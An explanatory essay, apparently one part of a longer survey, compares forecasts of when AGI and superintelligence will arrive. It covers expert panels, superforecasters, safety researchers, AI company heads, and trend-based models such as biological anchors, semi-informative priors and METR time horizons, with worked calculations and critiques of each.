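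Toby Ord takes a middle position in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). He argues that AI improving AI probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, but he considers one a credible possibility and thinks that even smaller speed-ups make the process one of the biggest issues in AI. He wants a moratorium on superintelligence and a verifiable agreement between the United States and China, and he recommends preparing for both AGI next year and AGI after 2040.

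Another argument for a short gap is that AI has already covered a larger distance quickly. In many fields it has gone from worse than a child to expert level in a few years, and Alexander expects the step from expert to better than any genius to take less time because it is smaller. In chess and Go, programs needed only a few years to get from beating some professionals to beating everyone. But these games are favorable cases, because a program can play against itself millions of times and always find out who won, while a program that writes history or runs a company gets no such clear result.

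Alexander also gives reasons why progress might slow near the top of the human range. There is less training data from geniuses than from ordinary people. AI abilities are also uneven, so a system may beat an expert because it is far superior in some respects while still making foolish mistakes in others. Genius may require a whole set of skills without such gaps. Urban reports an older objection, that each further advance in intelligence may be exponentially harder than the last. If so, the growing difficulty could cancel out the benefit of the machine's growing intelligence.

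How fast technology spreads matters mainly for the century-in-a-year standard. Inventions usually come from many people tinkering with the previous generation of tools. If each generation takes more than a year to spread, Alexander notes, a hundred generations cannot fit into one year, however intelligent the inventors are. But he also points out that the world now discovers more in a year than it did in the whole century after 4100 BC, so an enormous acceleration is at least possible.

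Alexander puts the time from AGI to AI actually doing half of all knowledge work at a median of ten years. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread after they became invaluable for most jobs, and early AI has so far spread faster. Regulation could slow adoption, although the robotaxi company Waymo has had a regulatory delay of only about five years. A capable AI could also remove some of the usual obstacles by connecting itself to a company's systems and training the staff. Because his median for AI smarter than the top geniuses is only four years, Alexander expects that machines will probably surpass the best human scientists while many offices are still learning to use AI that matches their employees.

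## Who is asked: expert panels, superforecasters and safety researchers

In February 2026, 59 people prominent in AI safety estimated when there would be an even chance that AI could take over more than 90 percent of jobs. Their median answer was 2033. About two months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its standing panel of experts, about AI that outperforms professionals at non-physical work. The experts' median answer was 2050, assuming such AI arrives this century. The wording probably doesn't explain the gap, most of which seems to come from who answered. The safety group's question included physical jobs, and in ESPAI the question about occupations produced much later dates than the one about tasks, so the safety group's wording would probably lead to later dates.

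### A panel instead of a poll

ESPAI draws a new sample for every round, so its forecast dates can change because different people responded. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly. The institute started the panel in June 2025, sends it five or six forecasting questions about once a month, and plans to continue for at least three years. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and superforecasters receive $1,000. Murphy and colleagues report that in the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. Participants also explain their forecasts in writing, and the best explanations win prizes.

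Repeating a question to the same people shows whether they have changed their minds. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Answers were on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individuals' answers changed little, though 15 percent rose by more than a point and 11 percent fell by more than a point. ESPAI's results don't show how much of the 13-year shift between its 2022 and 2023 surveys came from people changing their minds.

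The institute also pays for accuracy, using scoring rules that reward honesty. Under squared error, someone who thinks an event is 70 percent likely and says so can expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 100 percent instead, her expected penalty rises to 0.30. The incentive to be honest is weaker when only the top scorers win large prizes, because an extreme forecast may then be the best way to finish first. It hardly exists for a question about 2050, since the money would come too late to matter to most people. LEAP's accuracy prizes therefore encourage careful answers about the next few years much more than about the date of AGI.

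Over the first three surveys, 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. The institute looked for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited authors, contributors to leading models and staff of well-known think tanks. Its published results weight the four fields equally, so economists and policy specialists make up half of LEAP's expert opinion. ESPAI's respondents, in contrast, have all published technical AI research. The mix of fields matters less than it might, because Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four.

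About 7 percent of the roughly 4,000 people on the institute's lists completed a survey. The share was 11 percent for policy specialists but only 3.5 percent for people in industry. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18 percent of those invited and 8 percent of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14 percent of those invited and 28 percent of those who answered, although the institute defines these ties broadly, including anyone whose work focuses on AI safety.

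To correct for this, the institute weights the answers so that the sample resembles the invitation list in age, gender, education and several other traits. After weighting, laboratory employees count for 16 percent and people with ties to effective altruism for 12 percent. The main results barely change, but this doesn't show that people with ties to effective altruism think like everyone else. If their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2060 were 20 points higher than the others', cutting their share from 28 to 12 percent would lower the average by only about 3 points. Weighting also can't show whether the laboratory employees who found time for a monthly survey think like the colleagues who didn't.

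### Even odds in 2057, not 2050

LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, asked the panel about AGI. In that question, AGI means the affordable commercial system described in the first section, which outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work. The comparison is with professionals in 2025, so the standard does not rise if people become more productive. A footnote in the institute's summary describes a stricter test, in which the system must beat the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. The institute does not explain the discrepancy.

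As the first section showed, the experts' year of 2050 is not a 50 percent date. It assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, to which the median expert gave only an 80 percent chance. Multiplying by that 80 percent works for other years too:

| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25 percent | 20 percent |
| 2050 | 50 percent | 40 percent |
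| 2060 | about 67 percent | about 53 percent |
| 2065 | 75 percent | 60 percent |
| 2100 | 100 percent | 80 percent |

The row for 2060 assumes that the chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, so the overall chance passes 50 percent in 2057 or 2058. If the chance rose faster at first, it would pass 50 percent about a year earlier. "A 50 percent chance by 2060" is therefore a fair summary of this panel's forecast for AGI as the institute defines it. The panel gave no such date for superintelligence.

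Multiplying two group medians as if they were one person's opinions can give a misleading date, depending on how the experts' answers are paired. For example, three experts might give AGI a 100, 80 and 20 percent chance of arriving this century and, if it does, median arrival years of 2035, 2050 and 2090. The group medians are 80 percent and 2050. The first expert reaches even odds in 2035, the second around 2057 and the third never, so the middle date matches the one calculated from the group medians. If the first and third experts swapped years, the group medians would stay the same, but the first expert would not reach even odds until 2090, which would become the middle date. The first pairing seems much more likely, because people who doubt that AGI will come this century presumably also expect it late. The institute could settle this by doing the multiplication for each panelist and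 publishing the median result.

Superforecasters also put the chance of the event this century at 80 percent, but their median year, again assuming that it happens, was slightly earlier, at 2047. This makes their overall chance by 2047 40 percent. If their probabilities rise after that year as fast as the experts' do after their own median, they reach 50 percent in about 2054 or 2055.

All these figures concern a vote that may never take place. The institute has committed to three years of surveys, but the question runs to 2100, when few of today's panelists will be alive. Forecasters therefore had to imagine who would be on the panel in the future and how readily they would apply the word "AGI". The panel might recognize AGI years after it had arrived if its members were cautious, or vote too early if they were easily impressed.

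The forecast is also more than half a year old. The institute's posts on the next two surveys, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, give no new date for AGI. Both surveys include questions about what would follow if AI progress by 2030 is slow or rapid.

### What superforecasters expected in 2022

The institute had asked superforecasters about AI once before, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Eighty superforecasters and 89 experts on various global risks spent four months forecasting, arguing in teams and revising their answers. They stopped at the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. For distant events, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

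Forecasters answered one question about the philosopher Nick Bostrom and another about "advanced AI". Afterwards, many of them filled in a follow-up questionnaire, without prizes or teamwork. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the medians:

| Forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2030 | 1 percent | 3 percent | 9 percent |
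| The same by 2050 | 20.5 percent | 45.5 percent | 46 percent |
| The same by 2100 | 74.8 percent | 85 percent | 87 percent |
| 50 percent date for advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| AGI by 2070 (follow-up) | 13 percent | 25 percent | 20 percent |

The superforecasters' date for advanced AI is another source of the number 2060, and it also has little to do with superintelligence. To count as advanced AI, a single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions well across many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. A machine could do all of this without being able to run a business or repair a sink. Even so, the superforecasters' 90 percent range for the date was wide, from 2035 to 2120.

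Their answers about AGI are hard to reconcile. A straight line between the Bostrom figures for 2050 and 2100 gives about a 42 percent chance by 2070. In the follow-up, the superforecasters gave AGI only 13 percent by the same year. The definitions explain some of this, because the follow-up asked for cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or for an equally profound transformation, while the tournament relied on Bostrom's judgment. (Bostrom would be 127 in 2100, so forecasters presumably treated the last of those dates as a question about AI rather than about him.)

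But the follow-up answers are also inconsistent with each other. About 26 percent of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2070, yet about 38 percent agreed that it "will arise within the next 50 years", which meant by 2072. Among experts, the figures were 36 and 61 percent. Two extra years can't explain such large gaps. Many of these people probably had no settled date in mind and worked out a new one for each question.

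The results for AI experts deserve little weight, because only five of them answered the Bostrom question and only nine answered the one about advanced AI. Discussion during the tournament narrowed the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI by 38 percent but widened the spread of the nine AI experts' dates by 35 percent. The superforecasters' agreement could mean that they had found the better arguments, or that people trained in the same methods tend to settle on the same date.

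Superforecasters' 2022 forecasts were made before ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest. They expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did in 2022, but in the 2026 LEAP survey they expected AGI three years earlier than the experts did. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, while the experts said 2030. People who still cite superforecasters as the skeptics about AI are relying on the 2022 forecasts.

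### People who work on AI safety

The 59 respondents in February 2026 were guests at the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of people who work on risks to humanity's survival. The survey defined AGI as a system, or a collection of systems, that could do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. As in ESPAI, the question was about when this would be feasible, not when it would be adopted. The middle half of the dates by which respondents gave AGI a 50 percent chance ran from 2031 to 2036. The latest was 2045, five years before the LEAP experts' median.

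Several respondents said they had given later dates because of physical jobs, in one case by one to three years. So they expected AI to master office work almost two decades sooner than the median LEAP expert did.

One reason is selection, since someone who thinks AGI is a century away is unlikely to build a career around its dangers or be invited to such a meeting. The published results also leave out guests who did not agree to share their answers. A median of 2033 therefore shows what people in this field believe, and using it as evidence that the field is right to worry would be circular.

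Selection does not make them wrong, however. Some of them have thought about the question for longer than almost anyone on LEAP, and they may have entered the field because they noticed something early. The poll doesn't show whether they became alarmed after studying the evidence or were alarmed first and then read mostly each other's work. Respondents who expected AGI sooner were only somewhat more pessimistic about the outcome, with a correlation of −0.25 between their AGI dates and their estimates of existential risk.

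Expectations in this community can also change fast. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the team behind *AI 2027* judged in February that progress was running at about two thirds of the pace in their scenario, and moved their likely dates for AGI later, to between 2029 and 2032. By November, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, they and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had moved to much earlier dates after a new report by METR. Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, lower than the team's figure. He also complains that many people were only catching up with evidence they could have acted on months before. A poll of the same 59 people today might well give a date earlier than 2033.

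### Heads of AI companies

The people who run the leading laboratories have given some of the earliest dates, several of which Murphy and colleagues collected. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, saying in August 2025 that it might take five to ten years, possibly closer to five. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said there was about a 100 percent chance that AI would exceed the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030.

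Only Musk clearly predicted superintelligence, and he also expressed the least doubt. These remarks are much harder to interpret than survey answers because the speakers chose their own terms and mostly gave a year without a probability. A listener can't tell whether "2027" is a median, a most likely year or an aspiration.

Technology executives do not all agree either. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Marc Benioff of Salesforce, who called the excitement about AGI "hypnosis", and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd". Suleyman's remark may be about whether the goal is worth pursuing rather than when anyone could reach it. The article contrasts the laboratory heads with LEAP's experts, but it relies on the 23 percent figure for rapid progress, which was a predicted share of panelists'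 votes, not a probability.

Heads of AI companies benefit from predicting early dates. They need to raise enormous sums and recruit people who could work elsewhere, which is easier if superintelligent AI seems close. A commenter under the forum post *The case for AGI by 2030* compares them to the heads of cryptocurrency and tobacco companies, whom nobody treats as neutral authorities on their own products, and concludes that their dates are weak evidence.

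A small calculation shows what "weak" could mean. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AGI is less than five years away. A disinterested expert would announce this 90 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false. Hearing her say it should raise the listener's estimate to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66 percent

If a company head would say the same thing 60 percent of the time even when it is false, the estimate rises only to 39 percent. The announcement is still evidence, but much weaker evidence. These rates are invented, and the disagreement about company heads is about how often they would say such a thing when it is false.

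There are reasons to set it lower. Saying that a product may soon surpass all of humanity invites regulation, and a failed prediction damages their credibility with the same investors. Many of these people also already expected AGI when they founded or joined a company to build it, so they may believe what they say for the same reason that safety researchers do. Their recent record is better than their critics assumed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that company leaders had expected slightly too much progress, AI experts too little, and superforecasters even less.

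Other groups have interests too, though smaller ones. Safety organizations find it easier to raise money when danger seems near, and an academic who has spent years saying that current methods will fail has a reputation to protect. LEAP received funding from Open Philanthropy, which has long supported work on AI risk. The institute's scoring and published methods limit how far a funder's views could shape the results, while an interview with a chief executive has no comparable check.

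### Does building AI help in forecasting it?

People who train new AI models know things that outsiders don't, such as which methods worked last month and what an unreleased system can do. This knowledge should help most with forecasts over the next year or so. It helps less with forecasts for 2060, because nobody has inside knowledge of systems that don't yet exist.

Insiders may also assume that the rest of the world will soon work the way their own company does. Amodei forecast that AI would be doing 90 percent of US coding within six months, which one LEAP expert called a "fantastic dud". The forecast was wrong about the country, but within a year it had come true at his own company, Anthropic. Observer reports that in January 2026 the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, said AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code.

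Working in AI research more broadly gives less of an advantage. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that the researchers surveyed by ESPAI in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027. In 2023, when AI could arguably already do this, they said 2025. Most published researchers work on narrow problems, and expertise in one of these is little help in predicting how fast the whole field will move.

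Superforecasters have the opposite profile. They qualified by finishing in the top 2 percent of a US government forecasting tournament, or through similar results on a public forecasting site, mostly on questions about politics and economics. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that they could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Their record covers only short horizons, however, and 2060 is more than 12,000 days away. The same article reports that AI systems now match superforecasters on a changing set of questions, and that one of them won a Metaculus tournament in September 2026. An AI's estimate of the date of superintelligence would have the same limitation, since its record also covers only short horizons.

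Murphy and colleagues tested whether people with better general forecasting skill give different answers about AI, using members of the public who had taken part in earlier forecasting studies. The correlations between past accuracy and AI forecasts were all weak, between −0.2 and 0.27. The more accurate people tended to expect slower progress in drug discovery and self-driving taxis, but more investment in AI and more people using it for companionship.

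The skills needed to forecast AI may be changing. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with a good record on AI earned it by taking technical trends seriously, and that their forecasts about politics and culture were much worse. Politics, the economy and relations between countries increasingly influence what happens in AI. Engineers may be the best people to ask whether a machine could be superintelligent by 2060 if research continues undisturbed. Forecasting whether it will be disrupted is closer to the work on which superforecasters built their reputation, though they too have little record beyond a year or two.

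LEAP may eventually provide better evidence. Its organizers plan to check whether the panelists who prove most accurate about the next few years have different long-run views from the rest. If they do, the institute could report their AGI dates separately. It would still have to assume that people who forecast 2027 accurately will also forecast 2060 better than others, and it cannot test that assumption for decades.

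## Dates derived from trends and models

Forecasters can also calculate a date from stated assumptions about AI progress instead of asking people for one. Anyone who doubts an assumption can change it and see how far the date moves. Calculated dates vary at least as much as survey answers. A 2021 report gave AGI a 13 percent chance by 2060, while the forecasters behind *AI 2027* concluded in November 2026 that AI will probably be able to take over AI research during 2027.

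### How long people have been trying

In his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson considered what someone should expect if they knew only how long researchers had been trying to build AGI, how much effort they had put in, and that they had not yet succeeded. He called the answer a semi-informative prior. A prior is the probability a person assigns before studying the detailed evidence.

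The simplest version counts each calendar year as one attempt. Let *f* be the chance of success in the first year. Every failure makes success in the next year look a little less likely, and after *m* failed years that chance is

1 / (1/*f* + *m*)

With *f* = 1/300, the chance is 1 in 300 in the first year and 1 in 370 after 70 failures. To find the chance of success at some point in the next *n* years, multiply together the chances of failing in each of them and subtract the result from 1. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

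chance of success = 1 − (1/*f* + *m* − 1) / (1/*f* + *m* + *n* − 1)

Davidson started the count in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop. By 2020 researchers had failed for 64 years, and 2060 was 40 years away:

1 − (300 + 64 − 1) / (300 + 64 + 40 − 1) = 1 − 363/403 ≈ 9.9 percent

The answer depends heavily on *f*.

| First-year chance (*f*) | AGI by 2060, seen from 2020 | AGI by 2060, seen from 2026 |
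|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 38 percent | 32 percent |
| 1/100 | 20 percent | 17 percent |
| 1/300 | 10 percent | 8 percent |
| 1/1000 | 4 percent | 3 percent |

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for such problems sets *f* at 1/2. This value is hard to defend here because it would have given the Dartmouth researchers an even chance of finishing within a year. Davidson preferred values around 1/300, based on how often people succeed at other ambitious research goals. The starting date matters much less. Counting from 2012, when deep learning took off, raises the 9.9 percent only to 11.5.

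Davidson's central estimates were 8 percent by 2036, 13 percent by 2060 and 20 percent by 2100. They are higher than the figures based on calendar years alone because he also tried measuring attempts by the number of researchers and the amount of computing power. Both have grown fast, so by these measures a recent decade contains far more attempts than the 1960s did.

The method counts a year in which AI learned to write software as a failure, just like a year in the 1970s when funding was cut. Davidson deliberately left out such evidence. His 13 percent is a reasonable starting point, but a poor estimate for anyone who has looked at current systems.

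### Computing power needed and computing power affordable

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used more evidence in a 2020 draft report. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system and when someone would be able to pay for it. Her approach is known as biological anchors because she based the computation estimate on comparisons with living things.

One anchor is the computation a human brain does while growing up. At roughly 10^15 operations a second for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, that is 10^24 operations. The largest anchor is all the computation done by our ancestors' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41 operations. She spread her probability over all the anchors but gave most of it to those in between, which assume a system about as powerful as a brain and estimate its training cost from experience with machine learning.

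The amount needed falls over time as algorithms improve. The amount a developer can afford rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. For any year *t*, the two curves give a probability:

P(transformative AI by *t*) = P(computation needed in *t* ≤ computation affordable in *t*)

An example with invented numbers shows how this produces a date. In 2020, a developer can afford 10^24 operations but needs 10^33, a gap of about 30 doublings. If the requirement halves every three years, and budgets and the computation a dollar buys each double every two and a half, the gap shrinks by 1.13 doublings a year and closes in 2046. A requirement a hundred times larger would delay this by only six years, to 2052. An error of that size is therefore tolerable, but the anchors differ by a factor of 10^17. Budgets also can't keep doubling forever, and once they stop, the same factor of a hundred adds nine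 years.

In Karnofsky's summary, Cotra's report gave transformative AI a better than 10 percent chance by 2036, about 50 percent by 2055 and about 80 percent by 2100. The weakest step in the report is using biology to estimate how much computation is needed to train such a system. Training a neural network is not much like growing up or evolving, so there is no strong reason to expect it to take a similar amount of computation. The wide range of biological anchors allows for this, but the weight given to each is a matter of judgment. In 2022 Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she now had a lower bar for transformative AI in mind.

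### Karnofsky's even odds by 2060

Karnofsky combined these two reports with the 2016 survey of AI researchers in a 2021 post on Cold Takes. He was forecasting AI, not necessarily superintelligent, that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He expected such automation to be enough to transform the world.

| | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
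| Survey of AI researchers | 20 percent | 50 percent | 70 percent |
| Biological anchors | over 10 percent | about 53 percent (interpolated) | 80 percent |
| Semi-informative priors | 8 percent | 13 percent | 20 percent |
| Karnofsky's own estimate | over 10 percent | about 50 percent | about 67 percent |

He reached his estimate by judgment rather than a formula. A plain average of the three figures for 2060 is 39 percent, and a weighted average reaches 50 percent only if the priors get a weight of about 4 percent. That low weight fits how he used Davidson's report, which he discussed as part of the burden of proof. He took it as a reason not to find early transformative AI too surprising, rather than as a forecast. He treated economic history the same way, including a projection of past growth that implied the world economy would be growing by more than 30 percent a year at some point between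 2043 and 2065.

Both of the main inputs to Karnofsky's 2060 date have since changed. The survey's latest round gives a 50 percent date of 2042, and Cotra's 2022 revision gives 2040, so repeating the exercise with those figures would give a date close to 2040. Karnofsky's date was a fair reading of the evidence in 2021 but is now out of date.

He conceded at the time that no field of experts studies this question. Before joining Anthropic in 2025, he also warned against leaving the question to AI developers, which he compared to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change.

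### From task lengths to an automated coder

Neither report could use measurements of AI doing long stretches of real work, because AI could not yet do such work. METR now publishes such a measurement, called the time horizon. It is the length of task that a system completes at a given success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent, with length measured as the hours a human expert would need.

The AI Futures Project bases its model on this trend. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The next milestones are an AI that can replace all the company's researchers and then one at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last is superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at those tasks.

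A simplified version of the first step uses three numbers. METR's 80 percent horizon for Anthropic's Mythos model was about three hours in May 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports Kokotajlo's estimates that the horizon doubles every four months and that an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one year. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the horizon must double 9.4 times, which takes 38 months and gives a date of mid-2029.

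That is later than Kokotajlo's median at the time, mid-2028, because he expects the doublings to speed up. If each takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the same 9.4 doublings take only 25 months, which gives mid-2028. On that assumption, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months, so the horizon would then become infinite. A small change in the assumed shape of the trend therefore changes the forecast a lot, and there is not yet enough data to tell which shape is right. The AI Futures Project lists this among the method's "huge weaknesses", and adds that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough for an Automated Coder.

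In August 2026 the project added a second method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the current speed-up is 2, that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would bring the speed-up to 20. The speed-up minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

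The starting value of 2 is very uncertain. A METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times faster, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees, who may be biased the other way, reported a fourfold speed-up. Starting from 1.2 gives a date of May 2029, and starting from 4 gives September 2027.

A third method, based on the revenue of the leading AI company, gave a similar date. Kokotajlo was struck by the agreement and became somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves less weight than he gives it, because the same three people chose the inputs for all the methods. They admit that they may have favoured numbers that confirmed what they already believed.

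### Feedback on research, and the long tail

After the Automated Coder, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The size of this speedup is probably the most important assumption in the model, and the one that has changed the dates most.

The version released in December 2025 put full automation of coding about three years later than the project's earlier model, mainly because the team expected AI to speed up research less before that point. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) gives the resulting dates as May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. That gap of about three years is close to Alexander's median of four years for a similar step. The dates also depended on whose settings the website showed. According to Longterm Wiki, the project later switched the default from Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo's to reduce confusion.

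In January 2026 the forecasters' own ranges for superintelligence were very wide. Kokotajlo's ran from 2027 at the 10th percentile to 2195 at the 90th, and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165. Both ranges include 2060 and most other proposed dates. They extend so late because computing power and the research workforce can't keep growing at their current pace, and the AI Futures Project projects slower growth in both the further ahead it looks. If AI has not reached a milestone by the time that growth slows, each later year brings less progress, and the remaining probability spreads over many decades.

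The team's medians for the Automated Coder moved earlier in both of its next updates.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026, 10 to 90 percent range | January 2027 to April 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

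Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and read the same evidence, yet their August medians are more than two years apart and their 90th percentiles more than forty years apart. The AI Futures Project attributes much of their disagreement about the median to "a pure vibes-level difference". Kokotajlo finds it intuitive that coding agents will get there soon, and Lifland doesn't. Forecasters who use a model still have to rely on such intuitions, though the model makes them easier to locate.

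### The November revision

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted these estimates into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent.

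In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra works out how much more productive the researchers must have become. AI systems improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If algorithms had supplied half of the earlier improvement, they must now advance three times as fast for the total to double, because (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments, which Cotra combines in a standard economic formula:

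rate of discovery ∝ √(research labor × computing power for experiments)

Tripling the rate of progress without extra computing power takes nine times the research labor. Cotra estimates four to nine times, which she raises to about ten for the present because researchers find the easy ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. If better AI keeps multiplying research labor, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year.

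This argument depends heavily on the square root, which lets extra labor raise the rate of discovery without limit. If researchers must instead spend a fixed share of a project waiting for experiments, the speed-up soon levels off, as in the earlier example, where it could not exceed 2.5 times. METR's finding is about the present and doesn't show which formula will hold when AI supplies a hundred times today's labor.

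Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when AI could replace all of a company's researchers. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also ran their full model and kept only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. In Davidson's toy model, superintelligence is about a year away if better software alone can sustain a runaway process. In 2021, his prior probability of AGI by 2060 was 13 percent.

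All the authors now expect the automated researcher to arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The authors call for such a slowdown, which would make the dates later if governments or companies carried it out.

The surprise is evidence for earlier dates, but it may also mean the model is wrong, since the model gave the outcome less than a 4 percent chance. Filtering the simulations doesn't correct a faulty model. The team looked for a fault and reached no strong conclusion. The simple extrapolations are better support for a date in 2027 or 2028, since most of them don't use the model's assumptions about feedback.

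### Hidden evidence and messy work

The public can't check most of the evidence behind the November revision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who thinks the report "is missing too much". Critics also doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it depends on. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, agrees that the debate needs much more concrete evidence.

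Another criticism is that test tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that automatically graded tasks overstate AI's abilities, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons. He says the horizon at 80 percent success in OpenAI's internal data grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

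How much this delays the dates depends on whether horizons on real work are shorter by a constant factor or grow more slowly. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons on typical tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's tests, with no sign that the gap is growing rapidly. At four months per doubling, a factor of three delays the dates by only about six months. But if the horizon on real work doubles every seven months instead of four, the simple calculation gives late 2031 for the Automated Coder rather than mid-2029.

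OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers some evidence on the rate. From March to October, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the horizon at these modest success rates more than doubled in seven months. Naam could still be right about the horizon at 80 percent success, which is closer to what a company needs before it stops checking the work. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

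The time horizon is becoming a worse measure of AI capability. Redwood Research estimates that the horizon for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check is about 20 times METR's figure, so a single number describes less and less of what AI can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

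### Forecasters who changed their dates

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks how forecasts by thirteen people, Metaculus and FutureSearch have changed. Each had published at least two dated forecasts, with some measure of uncertainty, for AI that does most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. The definitions only roughly match, and FutureSearch had to estimate some of the ranges.

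Most of these forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and the start of 2025. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who published a revision between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier.

Critics took the later dates given in 2025 as an admission of error. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, wrote that AGI was not coming in 2027 and that even Kokotajlo now agreed it probably wouldn't arrive this decade. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes Kokotajlo's own estimate as "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. Marcus had also called the scenario's logic thin, and whether he is right about that doesn't depend on anyone's median date.

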